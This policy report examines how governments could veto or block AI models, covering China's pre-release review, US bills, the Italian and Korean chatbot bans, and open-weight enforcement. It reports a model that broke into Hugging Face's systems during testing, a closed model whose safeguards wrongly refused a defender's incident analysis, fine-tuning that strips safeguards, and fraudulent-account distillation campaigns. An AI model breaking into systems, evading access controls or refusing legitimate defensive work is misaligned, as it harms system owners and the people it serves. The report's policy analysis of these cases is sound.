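China reviews AI services before release under its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory or business that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that foreign developers, like Chinese ones, must submit their models to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

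The developer assesses its own service and then files the results. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions, covering political content as well as subjects such as discrimination and privacy. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

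These requirements bring the Chinese system closer to approval regulation than the AI Act. The tests come before release and have pass marks, and a service cannot lawfully open to the public until it has completed the process. But a model could pass all the tests and still be very good at hacking.

The 2024 document also required companies that build on someone else's model to use one the regulator had registered. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the review by putting its own name on an American chatbot. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

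The leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the review, because the developers also exclude Chinese users under their own policies, partly for security reasons. An American developer that wanted to enter would probably need a separate, censored version. Even if building one were technically easy, the company could lose a good deal of trust at home.

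In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman said that Apple would use Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China. Apple could then offer AI features there without getting an American model through the review. In this case China's rules affected which company's model Apple chose but did not require changes to the American models that Apple uses elsewhere.

### What the American bills would do about foreign models

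None of the three bills described earlier is law. If Congress passed one, the government's power over releases would be straightforward to use against an American developer but might be much harder to use against a foreign one.

- **The MONITOR Act** would give a Chinese company a reason to apply for approval if it wanted American customers for a hosted model. One that published its weights on a Chinese website might not apply, and Congress would have to decide whether American downloads made this a release in the United States.
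- **The SAFE AI Act** draft would rely on government evaluators to test models before internal use, which they can do at an office in San Francisco. They could not do it in Beijing without the company's agreement, and probably the Chinese government's.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, in its July version, tied registration partly to a developer's spending. A foreign company that trained a comparable model cheaply could have fallen below the threshold, and American officials would have struggled to check the accounts of one that claimed to.

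Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate leaders were working on another proposal, which would let the government block unsafe models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Court review would help only those foreign developers willing to appear before an American judge.

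The debate about foreign models became urgent in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Just Security, US officials accused the company of training it on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. The officials then discussed several ways to restrict Chinese models, including a ban on government use, warnings from financial regulators, and emergency economic powers that could forbid commercial transactions. Some suggested using export controls to restrict what American companies import, an idea Just Security calls "puzzling".

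American companies also opposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group of 179 AI companies asked the administration not to impose them, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined the request. These companies use the models themselves or want to protect open models in general. A host government that refuses a foreign model may therefore have to overcome resistance from domestic businesses, even when the developer does not fight the decision.

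Just Security recommends testing all sufficiently capable models for safety and allowing those that pass into the American market. The American tests of Kimi K3 had already shown that such testing is feasible. A government can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer, which the Commission could not do with Mythos Preview.

The United States already has one strong power over foreign software. The Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in information technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary, a category that includes China and Russia. In June 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to American customers and, from late September, from sending updates to existing customers. The department could try to do the same to a hosted model from a Chinese company. But the power depends on where a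 company comes from, so it would not cover a dangerous model from France or Canada.

### What makes an order enforceable

Whether a foreign developer obeys an order depends largely on what it has in the country.

European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition software company with almost no presence in Europe. Clearview built its database from photographs on the internet, including pictures of Europeans. France fined it €20 million in 2022 and a further €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

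European regulators could not seize a Clearview office or bank account, and American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. The Dutch authority therefore said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. That might discourage them from travelling to Europe, but it gives regulators much less leverage than they would have if the directors were there.

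Frontier developers usually have more to lose. Google and Microsoft have thousands of employees and large data centres in the EU, and Anthropic has offices there. Regulators can question local staff, inspect premises and collect fines from local assets, subject to the usual court procedures. A developer could close a small office to escape this pressure, but moving a data centre would be much harder.

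A government can also act through the companies that deliver a product. A 2024 US law against the Chinese-owned app TikTok threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of up to $5,000 for each user. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores in January 2025 and restored it the following month, after the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. The threat of fines led the stores to remove an app they had no objection to themselves, but it worked only while the government seemed willing to enforce the law.

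The cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models could have a similar role for AI. The AI Act does not give them that role, since the Commission asks the model's provider to withdraw a model. Still, a cloud company would take a considerable legal risk if it kept selling a model after the Commission had told the provider to withdraw it.

Banks and card companies could stop payments to a developer that defied an order. This would hurt a company that relies on subscriptions, but it wouldn't affect free accounts, and a multinational customer could pay through an office abroad. Payment controls also don't work against a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money in its own country.

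A developer with few assets in a country may still obey an order there if it wants to open a data centre, win government contracts or launch its next model in that country, since an unpaid fine or a public dispute could spoil all of these plans. Moonshot might comply with a European order for that reason even if the Commission could not collect any money from it. If Moonshot decided that Europe was not worth the effort of complying, the Commission would have to turn to the cloud companies and businesses in Europe that were running the model.

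## What happened when countries cut off a hosted model?

A government that cannot reach a hosted model's developer can turn to the companies that connect the developer to its users. Regulators in Italy and South Korea have restricted chatbots since 2023, over privacy rather than dangerous abilities. American developers have also tried to block access from whole countries.

### Where access can be stopped

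A request to a hosted model travels from the user's device through an internet provider to servers owned by the developer or a cloud company. An app store may have supplied the app, and a payment firm may handle the subscription. Any of these companies can cut the user off, but each has different information about who the user is.

| Who acts | What it needs to know | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
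| Developer | Where the user is, judged from an internet address, phone number, bank card or identity document | People who appear to be elsewhere |
| App store | The country of the customer's store account | People who already have the app or use the website |
| Payment firm | Which payments go to the developer, and where the payer is | Free users, and companies that pay through a foreign office |
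| Cloud reseller | Who its business customer is, and who owns that business | Foreign subsidiaries, and the customer's own customers |
| Internet provider | Which internet addresses the service uses | People who route their traffic through another country |

The developer can do the most, but it has to be willing, and stricter identity checks also put off legitimate customers.

A government can turn to internet providers when the developer refuses to cooperate, since providers always have equipment in the country. They don't need to know anything about individual users, but they need an accurate list of addresses to block. This list can be hard to draw up when a service shares a cloud company's addresses with unrelated businesses. In 2018, Russia's regulator blocked millions of Amazon and Google addresses while trying to block the messaging app Telegram. Unrelated websites stopped working,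 but Telegram mostly stayed available.

A network block also misses products that contact the model from abroad. If an Italian company uses French accounting software with a built-in chatbot, the Italian internet provider sees only a connection to the French software company.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order telling OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante recounted the reasons in a later decision (Garante Privacy, 2024). OpenAI had not told people that it was using their data, and the authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train a model. Some of ChatGPT's statements about people were false, and the service had no age check, although OpenAI meant it for people aged 13 and over.

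The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and gave the company 20 days to report what it was doing to comply. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate, so the authority did not need to involve internet providers.

Less than two weeks later, the authority announced in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* that it would suspend the order if OpenAI met most of its demands by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and give a valid legal basis for training on it. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to that use and have false information about them corrected or deleted. It also had to start asking users their age straight away and introduce an age-verification system by the end of September.

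The authority accepted OpenAI's response and let ChatGPT return on 28 April. OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice and a form that let people across Europe object to training on their data. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. People could ask OpenAI to delete false statements about them, but the company said that correcting the statements was technically impossible for the time being.

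None of these changes affected what the AI model could do. Most involved web pages and forms, which OpenAI could easily vary by region, so it applied the age check in Italy and offered the objection form throughout Europe. In terms of the model described earlier, the cost of a separate version was very low.

OpenAI earned little in Italy. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. That would put the revenue below €1 million. OpenAI said it would appeal.

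OpenAI probably negotiated because defying Italy could have led to similar orders across the EU. Regulators elsewhere in the EU enforce the same privacy law, and they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the Italian order. A small country in a larger legal bloc can therefore have more leverage over a company than the company's sales there would suggest, at least when other members seem likely to follow.

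### How Italian programmers reacted

The ban came with almost no warning, which made it a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how much the Italians' output changed after the ban and subtracted the change among the Austrians and French over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all three countries equally.

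The two economists preferred to measure releases, which are finished versions of software that other people can download. On an average day, about 2.4 per cent of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published one. In the first two working days after the ban, the Italian share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, relative to the other countries. The drop was gone in the following days.

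This estimate is fragile. Its margin of error includes both a fall of a tenth and a fall of nine-tenths. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and among programmers who listed no organisation, there was no clear change on any measure.

Kreitmeir and Raschky reached a rather different conclusion in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which replaces their earlier paper, covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output on the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose too. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before overall but did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs.

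Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's code was often wrong in 2023 and that beginners lost time finding the mistakes. Programmers could also still use GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. Models now write far better code and do much more of a programmer's work, so a sudden ban would probably be more disruptive today.

The 2023 paper also looked for attempts to regain access. It compared Italy with other EU countries on daily Google searches about VPNs and daily users of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Both rose significantly in Italy after the ban. The 2024 paper calls this evidence "tentative". Neither measure shows how many people got back into ChatGPT, so that number is still unknown for the best-studied ban of a chatbot.

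Leakage also makes a ban's effects harder to measure. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, points out that researchers comparing countries count people who got around the ban as if they had lost access. If losing ChatGPT cuts a programmer's output by 10 per cent, but half of the programmers regain access at once, the researchers would find a fall of only 5 per cent. To reduce this problem, *Beyond Code* used only data from the first week of the ban, before many people had time to adapt.

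### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 a free chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek rose to the top of the app-store charts. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately. CEPS counts investigations of DeepSeek in 13 jurisdictions and notes that anyone could still download the model's weights.

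South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission acted less abruptly, announcing an investigation on 7 February and then recommending that DeepSeek suspend the service while it made improvements. DeepSeek admitted paying too little attention to Korean privacy law and accepted the recommendation, Fortune (2025) reported. Its apps were removed from Apple's and Google's Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February, according to the Associated Press's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

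The suspension stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* quotes the commission's advice that users avoid entering personal information until the commission had finished its investigation.

In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States. An official said in Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* that other chatbots also send data abroad, but DeepSeek had neither told its users nor asked their permission. The data included prompts that users had typed, which went to Volcano, a cloud business owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

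The commission told DeepSeek to have those prompts deleted, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) says the company had ten days to accept and 60 days to report on its progress. The app returned to the Korean stores on 28 April, after about ten weeks, with a new privacy policy. The commission concluded the case on 27 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

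South Korea got DeepSeek to change its practices, and the app is available there again. In Italy, the company at first rejected the regulator's authority, and it is unclear whether the regulator has lifted its order. DeepSeek later cooperated with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which closed a case about false answers in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings.

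A Korean investigator noted the contrast early on, saying in Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* that the commission knew of no other country where DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service. The procedure may have mattered, since South Korea let existing users keep using the service and gave DeepSeek a way to return to the market, whereas Italy issued its order two days after its first questions. But OpenAI had faced an equally sudden order in Italy and still negotiated. OpenAI was selling subscriptions in Europe, while DeepSeek gave its chatbot away and had less to lose. Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

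The Korean approach suits a privacy problem, which grows with each new user. It would do little against a model that helps people break into computer systems, because existing users could keep using it.

### Users and businesses that developers exclude

Some of the best evidence on leakage comes from developers that want to keep a country's users out. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and China's government blocked ChatGPT before Italy did. Leakage should be lower when the developer enforces a ban willingly than under a host country's veto, where the developer may be reluctant to look for hidden customers.

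Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026. It may ask for a government ID and a selfie from users who seem to be in an excluded country or reselling access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes mixed results in November: one user passed a check with a Chinese passport but later lost access, while others with Chinese passports kept their accounts. A passport does not show where its holder lives, just as an internet address could not show nationality when Washington restricted Fable 5 in June. As of 12 November, Anthropic had not said how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed.

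Businesses are easier to identify, but they can have subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* reported that Chinese companies were still using its models through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic therefore barred any organisation more than half owned by companies from an excluded country, wherever it operated. An executive estimated that the change would cost Anthropic the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

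The new rule did not end the practice. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, and others still had unauthorised access to Claude's programming tool, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* also names ByteDance and reports that some access came through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services. Anthropic responded that it was closing accounts and improving detection.

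Most companies have more to lose from breaking a national ban than these companies did from breaking Anthropic's terms of service. A bank or hospital that used a forbidden model at home would have to hide the payments from its auditors and could face action from its regulator. It would also depend on a service that might be cut off without warning. A veto will probably work better on such businesses than on individuals with free accounts, though nobody has measured the difference.

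### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

AI laboratories have stronger reasons than most users to get around a block, because distillation (training on another model's answers) lets them copy some of that model's abilities at much lower cost. The method can be legitimate, but American developers forbid competitors from distilling their models.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to Just Security, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its restrictions.

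Anthropic's later figures are much larger. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in June the company told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a single account might have looked ordinary.

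Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gives 2026 totals for five of them. The daily averages are calculated from those totals.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
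| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures are minimums because they include only the use that Anthropic detected and could attribute. They also come from a company that competes with these laboratories and supports tighter export controls. Anthropic did not publish its total traffic, so the share of use that leaked is unknown. Still, the figures show that a developer trying to exclude a country can serve that country's companies more than a million times a day.

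Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days and showed them the replies. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Similarly, people in a country that refused a model could still use it unknowingly if another company quietly used that model in its own product.

Anthropic has since made distillation harder. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, distillers were getting 90 to 99 per cent less data. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), that figure refers only to Claude's reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer, which is the part distillers value most. The number of people using Claude from excluded countries may have fallen much less.

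These defences also cost Anthropic money, because distillers pay for what they use. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the company gave up a meaningful amount of revenue and banned tens of thousands of accounts. A developer that resented a country's veto would have little reason to do the same. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also urged other American companies to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise move to less protected models.

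### Whom a safety veto most needs to stop

If a chatbot mishandles personal data or gives children unsuitable answers, the harm falls mostly on its ordinary users. A block that keeps most of those users out removes most of the harm, even if some people get around it. Italy and South Korea were dealing with this kind of problem.

A veto on frontier models is motivated by a different fear, that even a few people could do enormous damage by using a model for cyberattacks or to develop weapons. These people also have the strongest reasons to evade a block. They may be harder to catch than a distiller, because an attacker might need only one account for a few days, while a distiller needs millions of answers and so leaves a pattern across thousands of accounts.

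Anthropic's September report describes about 35 research projects that the company found in 30 days of activity it linked to state institutions in adversarial countries. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped to develop weapons. Anthropic's regional restrictions had failed to keep these researchers out.

Safeguards based on the subject of a request worked better in at least one of the report's cases. A researcher in an excluded country was studying a dangerous virus, and Claude's stronger models blocked questions on that subject. The researcher was left with two of the weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave only limited help. Similarly, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose protections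 they considered weaker.

Restricting a model to approved users seems to have worked better still. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only its chosen partners could use. It recommends the same approach for advanced biology, where its filters often cannot separate medical research from weapons work.

A regulator worried about determined attackers may therefore gain more by approving a model on condition that only verified users can access its most dangerous abilities. This restriction would also apply to anyone who disguised their location, but the regulator would have to rely on the developer to enforce it.

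## What can a veto do once the weights can be downloaded?

A developer can limit a model's dangerous abilities to verified users only if it runs the model and can turn people away. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them has a complete copy that they can run without the developer. A government can still act against the companies that store the model, run it or build products on it, but they account for only part of its use.

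### Why publication is hard to reverse

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, 11 days after it launched the hosted version. The model's page on the American file-sharing site Hugging Face (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and links to ModelScope, a similar Chinese site.

The first difficulty for a veto is that downloadable weights are easy to copy. Another user soon posted a copy of Moonshot AI's weights on Hugging Face, split into 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. The full set is about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive and takes less than four hours to download at one gigabit per second.

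If Hugging Face deleted its copies of the weights, people could still get them from ModelScope or from anyone who had already downloaded them. They could also use a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other without a central server. To remove every copy, a government would have to find those on its own territory and persuade other governments to remove the rest.

Users also modify the weights. They can train the model further on their own examples, compress it by storing each number less precisely, or merge it with another model. A filter that searches for the original files will not detect the modified ones, which may also have different names.

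MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that further training can also remove a model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model gave him instructions. The test does not prove that the instructions would have worked, but a hosted service could have refused the request or closed Yoon's account.

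When someone runs the model on their own computer, their requests don't go to Moonshot, so the company cannot see what they are doing or refuse to answer. It could withdraw their licence, but that would stop only people who comply with licences. If the Chinese government ordered a recall, Moonshot could not switch off these copies the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in support of open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. More than 270 organisations had signed the letter by August.

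CEPS notes that DeepSeek's weights stayed free to download after Italy's order against the app. Italy was trying to protect personal data, and the downloads did little to undermine that, because people who run the model on their own computers do not send their conversations to DeepSeek. If Italy had been worried about a dangerous ability in the model, the downloads would have defeated the order.

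Published weights don't improve unless someone trains them further, so users who want the newest abilities will eventually want the developer's next model. A government with influence over the developer may still be able to block that model.

### The hardware for a very large model

Downloading Kimi K3 is much easier than running it. The model consists largely of 896 "experts", sections that specialise during training. It uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so less than 4 per cent of its parameters, 104 billion of 2.8 trillion, are active at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them available.

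Moonshot stores most of the parameters in about four bits each, so the weights need at least 1.4 terabytes of memory. An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 or 32 gigabytes. The Hugging Face page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. Eight of those chips have more than 2 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the whole model, but such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars.

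There are cheaper ways to run Kimi K3. Hobbyists have linked 16 of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, which together have about 2 terabytes of memory, and some planned to try the model on them. A user could also leave the weights on a disk. Each token requires reading about 52 gigabytes of weights, so a disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second would allow one token roughly every five seconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take nearly an hour and a half. A long hacking attempt that used a million tokens would take two months, although keeping some of the weights in memory would speed it up.

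Most people will therefore use Kimi K3 through a company that has the hardware, which makes a ban easier to enforce than it would be for a model that runs on a laptop. This helps less against a criminal group or a foreign government that can afford to buy or rent its own server. A cloud company that rents out a bare server knows who is paying but may not know which model the customer has installed, and the customer can choose a data centre in another country.

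This advantage may also be temporary. Hardware improves, and developers can distil a large model into a smaller one. A rule that relied on the size of Kimi K3 would do little about a small model with the same dangerous capability.

### Who remains within reach

Hugging Face and similar sites are the obvious place to start enforcing a veto, because many users download models from them by default. CEPS calls such sites the chokepoint that a file passes through and wants the EU to give them legal obligations. Requiring them to remove forbidden models would stop casual downloads and make modified versions harder to find, but it would not stop anyone willing to use a torrent.

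Cloud companies have more control, since they can stop running the model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the American companies that can host Chinese models. NVIDIA offers Kimi K3 as a trial service on its website. These companies all have American offices and bank accounts, so the US government can enforce an order against them, which it cannot easily do against Moonshot.

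A veto can also reach companies that build products on the weights. Reuters reports in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service and that the programming tool Cursor's Composer 2 model is built on a version of Kimi. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American developer and use cheaper Chinese models for routine analysis.

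A government can also refuse to buy products that contain a model, which requires no control over anyone else. Its own agencies may still use such a model unless they are reminded not to. In September, Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Regulated businesses, such as banks, are nearly as easy to influence because they already answer to supervisors who can ask what software they use.

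Critics reply that a ban would stop only these law-abiding users. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who expects "bad actors abroad" to download the weights anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only people who obey them. He points out that governments ban child sexual abuse material even though some people still find it. In his view, a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, making it unattractive to ordinary companies and harder for criminals to find and run.

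MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary companies. The comparison with guns is less convincing, because each new gun has to be made and delivered, whereas one copy of the weights can supply everyone. He also writes that criminals would have to use a platform such as Hugging Face or an American cloud company, but they could use ModelScope and a foreign data centre instead. He recognises, though, that offshore facilities are the main weakness of a national ban.

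A ban can also take a useful model away from defenders. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing one of its models, the model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Just Security recounts that Hugging Face tried to use a closed American model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. A ban enforced through American companies would have denied Hugging Face that option without affecting an attacker abroad.

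### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 turned these questions into an urgent political dispute. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of website programming, at roughly 40 per cent lower cost. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took this as a reason to avoid new controls on AI. He blamed such controls on fear and on companies that wanted to hold back their rivals.

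Other officials took it as a reason to restrict Chinese models. They had been discussing restrictions since 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), and Kimi K3 revived their efforts.

The joint British and American tests gave them limited support. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the testers found Kimi K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. Under a well-made safety rule, the model's weak safeguards might have been grounds for objection, but its abilities would have been less of a concern than those of several American models.

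Much of the argument in Washington was instead about the allegation that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. Moonshot denied it and credited its own innovations. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Just Security, thought the timing made an effect from Fable 5 unlikely. Because of the American export order in June, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days in total when Kimi K3 came out.

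The case against Moonshot does not depend entirely on Fable 5, though. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot used Claude heavily from May onwards, it could have learned from older Claude models, but it would still be unclear how much of Kimi K3's ability came from them.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a more basic objection. The government complained about fraudulent API accounts and smuggled chips, and a closed-model developer could have committed both offences. Restricting the published weights would punish American users for past offences without closing the accounts or the smuggling routes.

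Two groups of companies wrote to the administration, and accounts of the dispute sometimes combine their letters. One letter came from the Little Tech Association, a new group that represents start-ups. Just Security reports 179 signatories, and HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports almost 200. The founders asked for "continued access" to open models already available worldwide, with targeted safeguards instead of broad prohibitions.

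The other was the letter that Microsoft published on 24 July. It defends open weights in general and does not mention China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted. None of its 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed later. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as an opponent of open models.

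Many of the signatories would have had to enforce a ban or obey it. They included Hugging Face, Microsoft, Amazon, Together AI and Fireworks, which store or run open models, and DoorDash, which uses one.

Anthropic signed neither letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position separately. Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights, he wrote, and banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures:

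- **Chip controls** that keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, with more action against smuggling.
- **Action against distillation** on an industrial scale.
- **Mandatory safety tests** for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Critics thought this amounted to an indirect ban. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused the company in its headline of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Just Security suspected that unproven charges of distillation would be used to exclude Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic does gain if those competitors have fewer chips and less access to Claude's answers. But the tests would apply to its own models too, and Amodei's argument against a ban on business use goes against the company's commercial interest.

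The companies largely won. The administration had considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers of open models. After the companies protested, it turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. As of 18 November, it had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

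### What American officials could still do

The table compares the main measures as they stood in late November 2026.

| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it would bind | What it would leave untouched | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Americans dealing with the named developer | Copies already downloaded, users abroad | Discussed, not used |
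| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act | Anyone sending American goods or technology to the developer | American use of published weights | Considered since 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | 2019 executive order based on the emergency powers | American companies that supply, install or use the model | Private copies, users abroad | Drafted in 2025, not issued |
| Trade-commission exclusion | Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 | Importers and sellers of products made by unfair means | Probably all downloads | Suggested by commentators |
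| Procurement bans | New legislation on government purchasing | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Other businesses and individuals | Before Congress |
| Official warnings | No special power needed | Nobody directly | Anyone willing to ignore them | Considered in 2025 and 2026 |
| Liability for hosts | An executive order, with no statute named | American companies that host Chinese models | People who run the model themselves | Considered in 2025 |
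| Disclosure | Undecided | Companies that use Chinese models | The use itself | Under discussion |

**Emergency economic powers** would let the president forbid transactions with Moonshot after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Americans could then no longer pay for its hosted service. It is less clear that the president could forbid them to use the weights, because the law exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers an AI model's weights.

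The Entity List restricts exports of American goods and technology to listed companies, as Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) explains. It does not directly restrict American access to those companies' models. A source told Axios that listing a Chinese laboratory would effectively cut off that access, but there is already some evidence that listing has little effect on downloads. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face could still use its GLM-5.2 model in 2026.

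Export controls can do more about a developer's next model than about weights that are already public. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued rules on remote access to advanced American chips, which require foreign data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The department also tightened licensing for chip sales to five countries where it considers diversion especially likely. A developer with fewer chips may train a weaker model or publish it later. The rules do not affect weights that are already public, which is consistent with Khawam's argument that export controls work only at the right chokepoints (2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

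Washington could try to require licenses to export American open weights, but developers would then have to check every downloader. Just Security warned in an article on software exports that this would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. China could impose a similar control on Moonshot and, unlike Washington, could do so before the company published a model. Beijing was reportedly weighing such restrictions in July (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

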